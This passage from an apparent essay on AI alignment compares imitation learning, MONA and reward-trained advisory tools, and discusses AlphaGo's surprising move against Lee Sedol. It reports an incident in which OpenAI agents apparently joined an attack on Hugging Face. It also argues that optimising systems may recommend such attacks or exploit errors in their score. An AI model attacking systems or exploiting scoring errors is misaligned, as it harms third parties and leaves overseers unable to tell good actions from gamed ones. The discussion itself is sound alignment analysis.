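The misbehaviour of these agents is a reason to favour imitation. A trusted engineer would almost certainly not have joined the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, so a good imitation of one wouldn't have either. But the incident doesn't show that Karnofsky's tools would be safe, because a tool that searched for the highest-scoring plan could have recommended the same attack. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to any tool whose advice people can't check. When people can check the advice, as with a formal proof, they can use a system trained by reward as a tool and get much of its ability.

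An imitation agent could be very useful without matching the best reward-trained systems, because it could work faster than the person, at any hour and in many copies. MONA can do somewhat better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the ideal MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the result the expert would expect to get by taking over after it.

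But neither approach is likely to find a move like the one AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an imitator would almost never have played it and an overseer would have rated it badly. The rules of Go determine who wins, so training a program to find such moves carried little risk. When the score can be wrong, an action that experts can't understand may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the score, and people may be unable to tell which.
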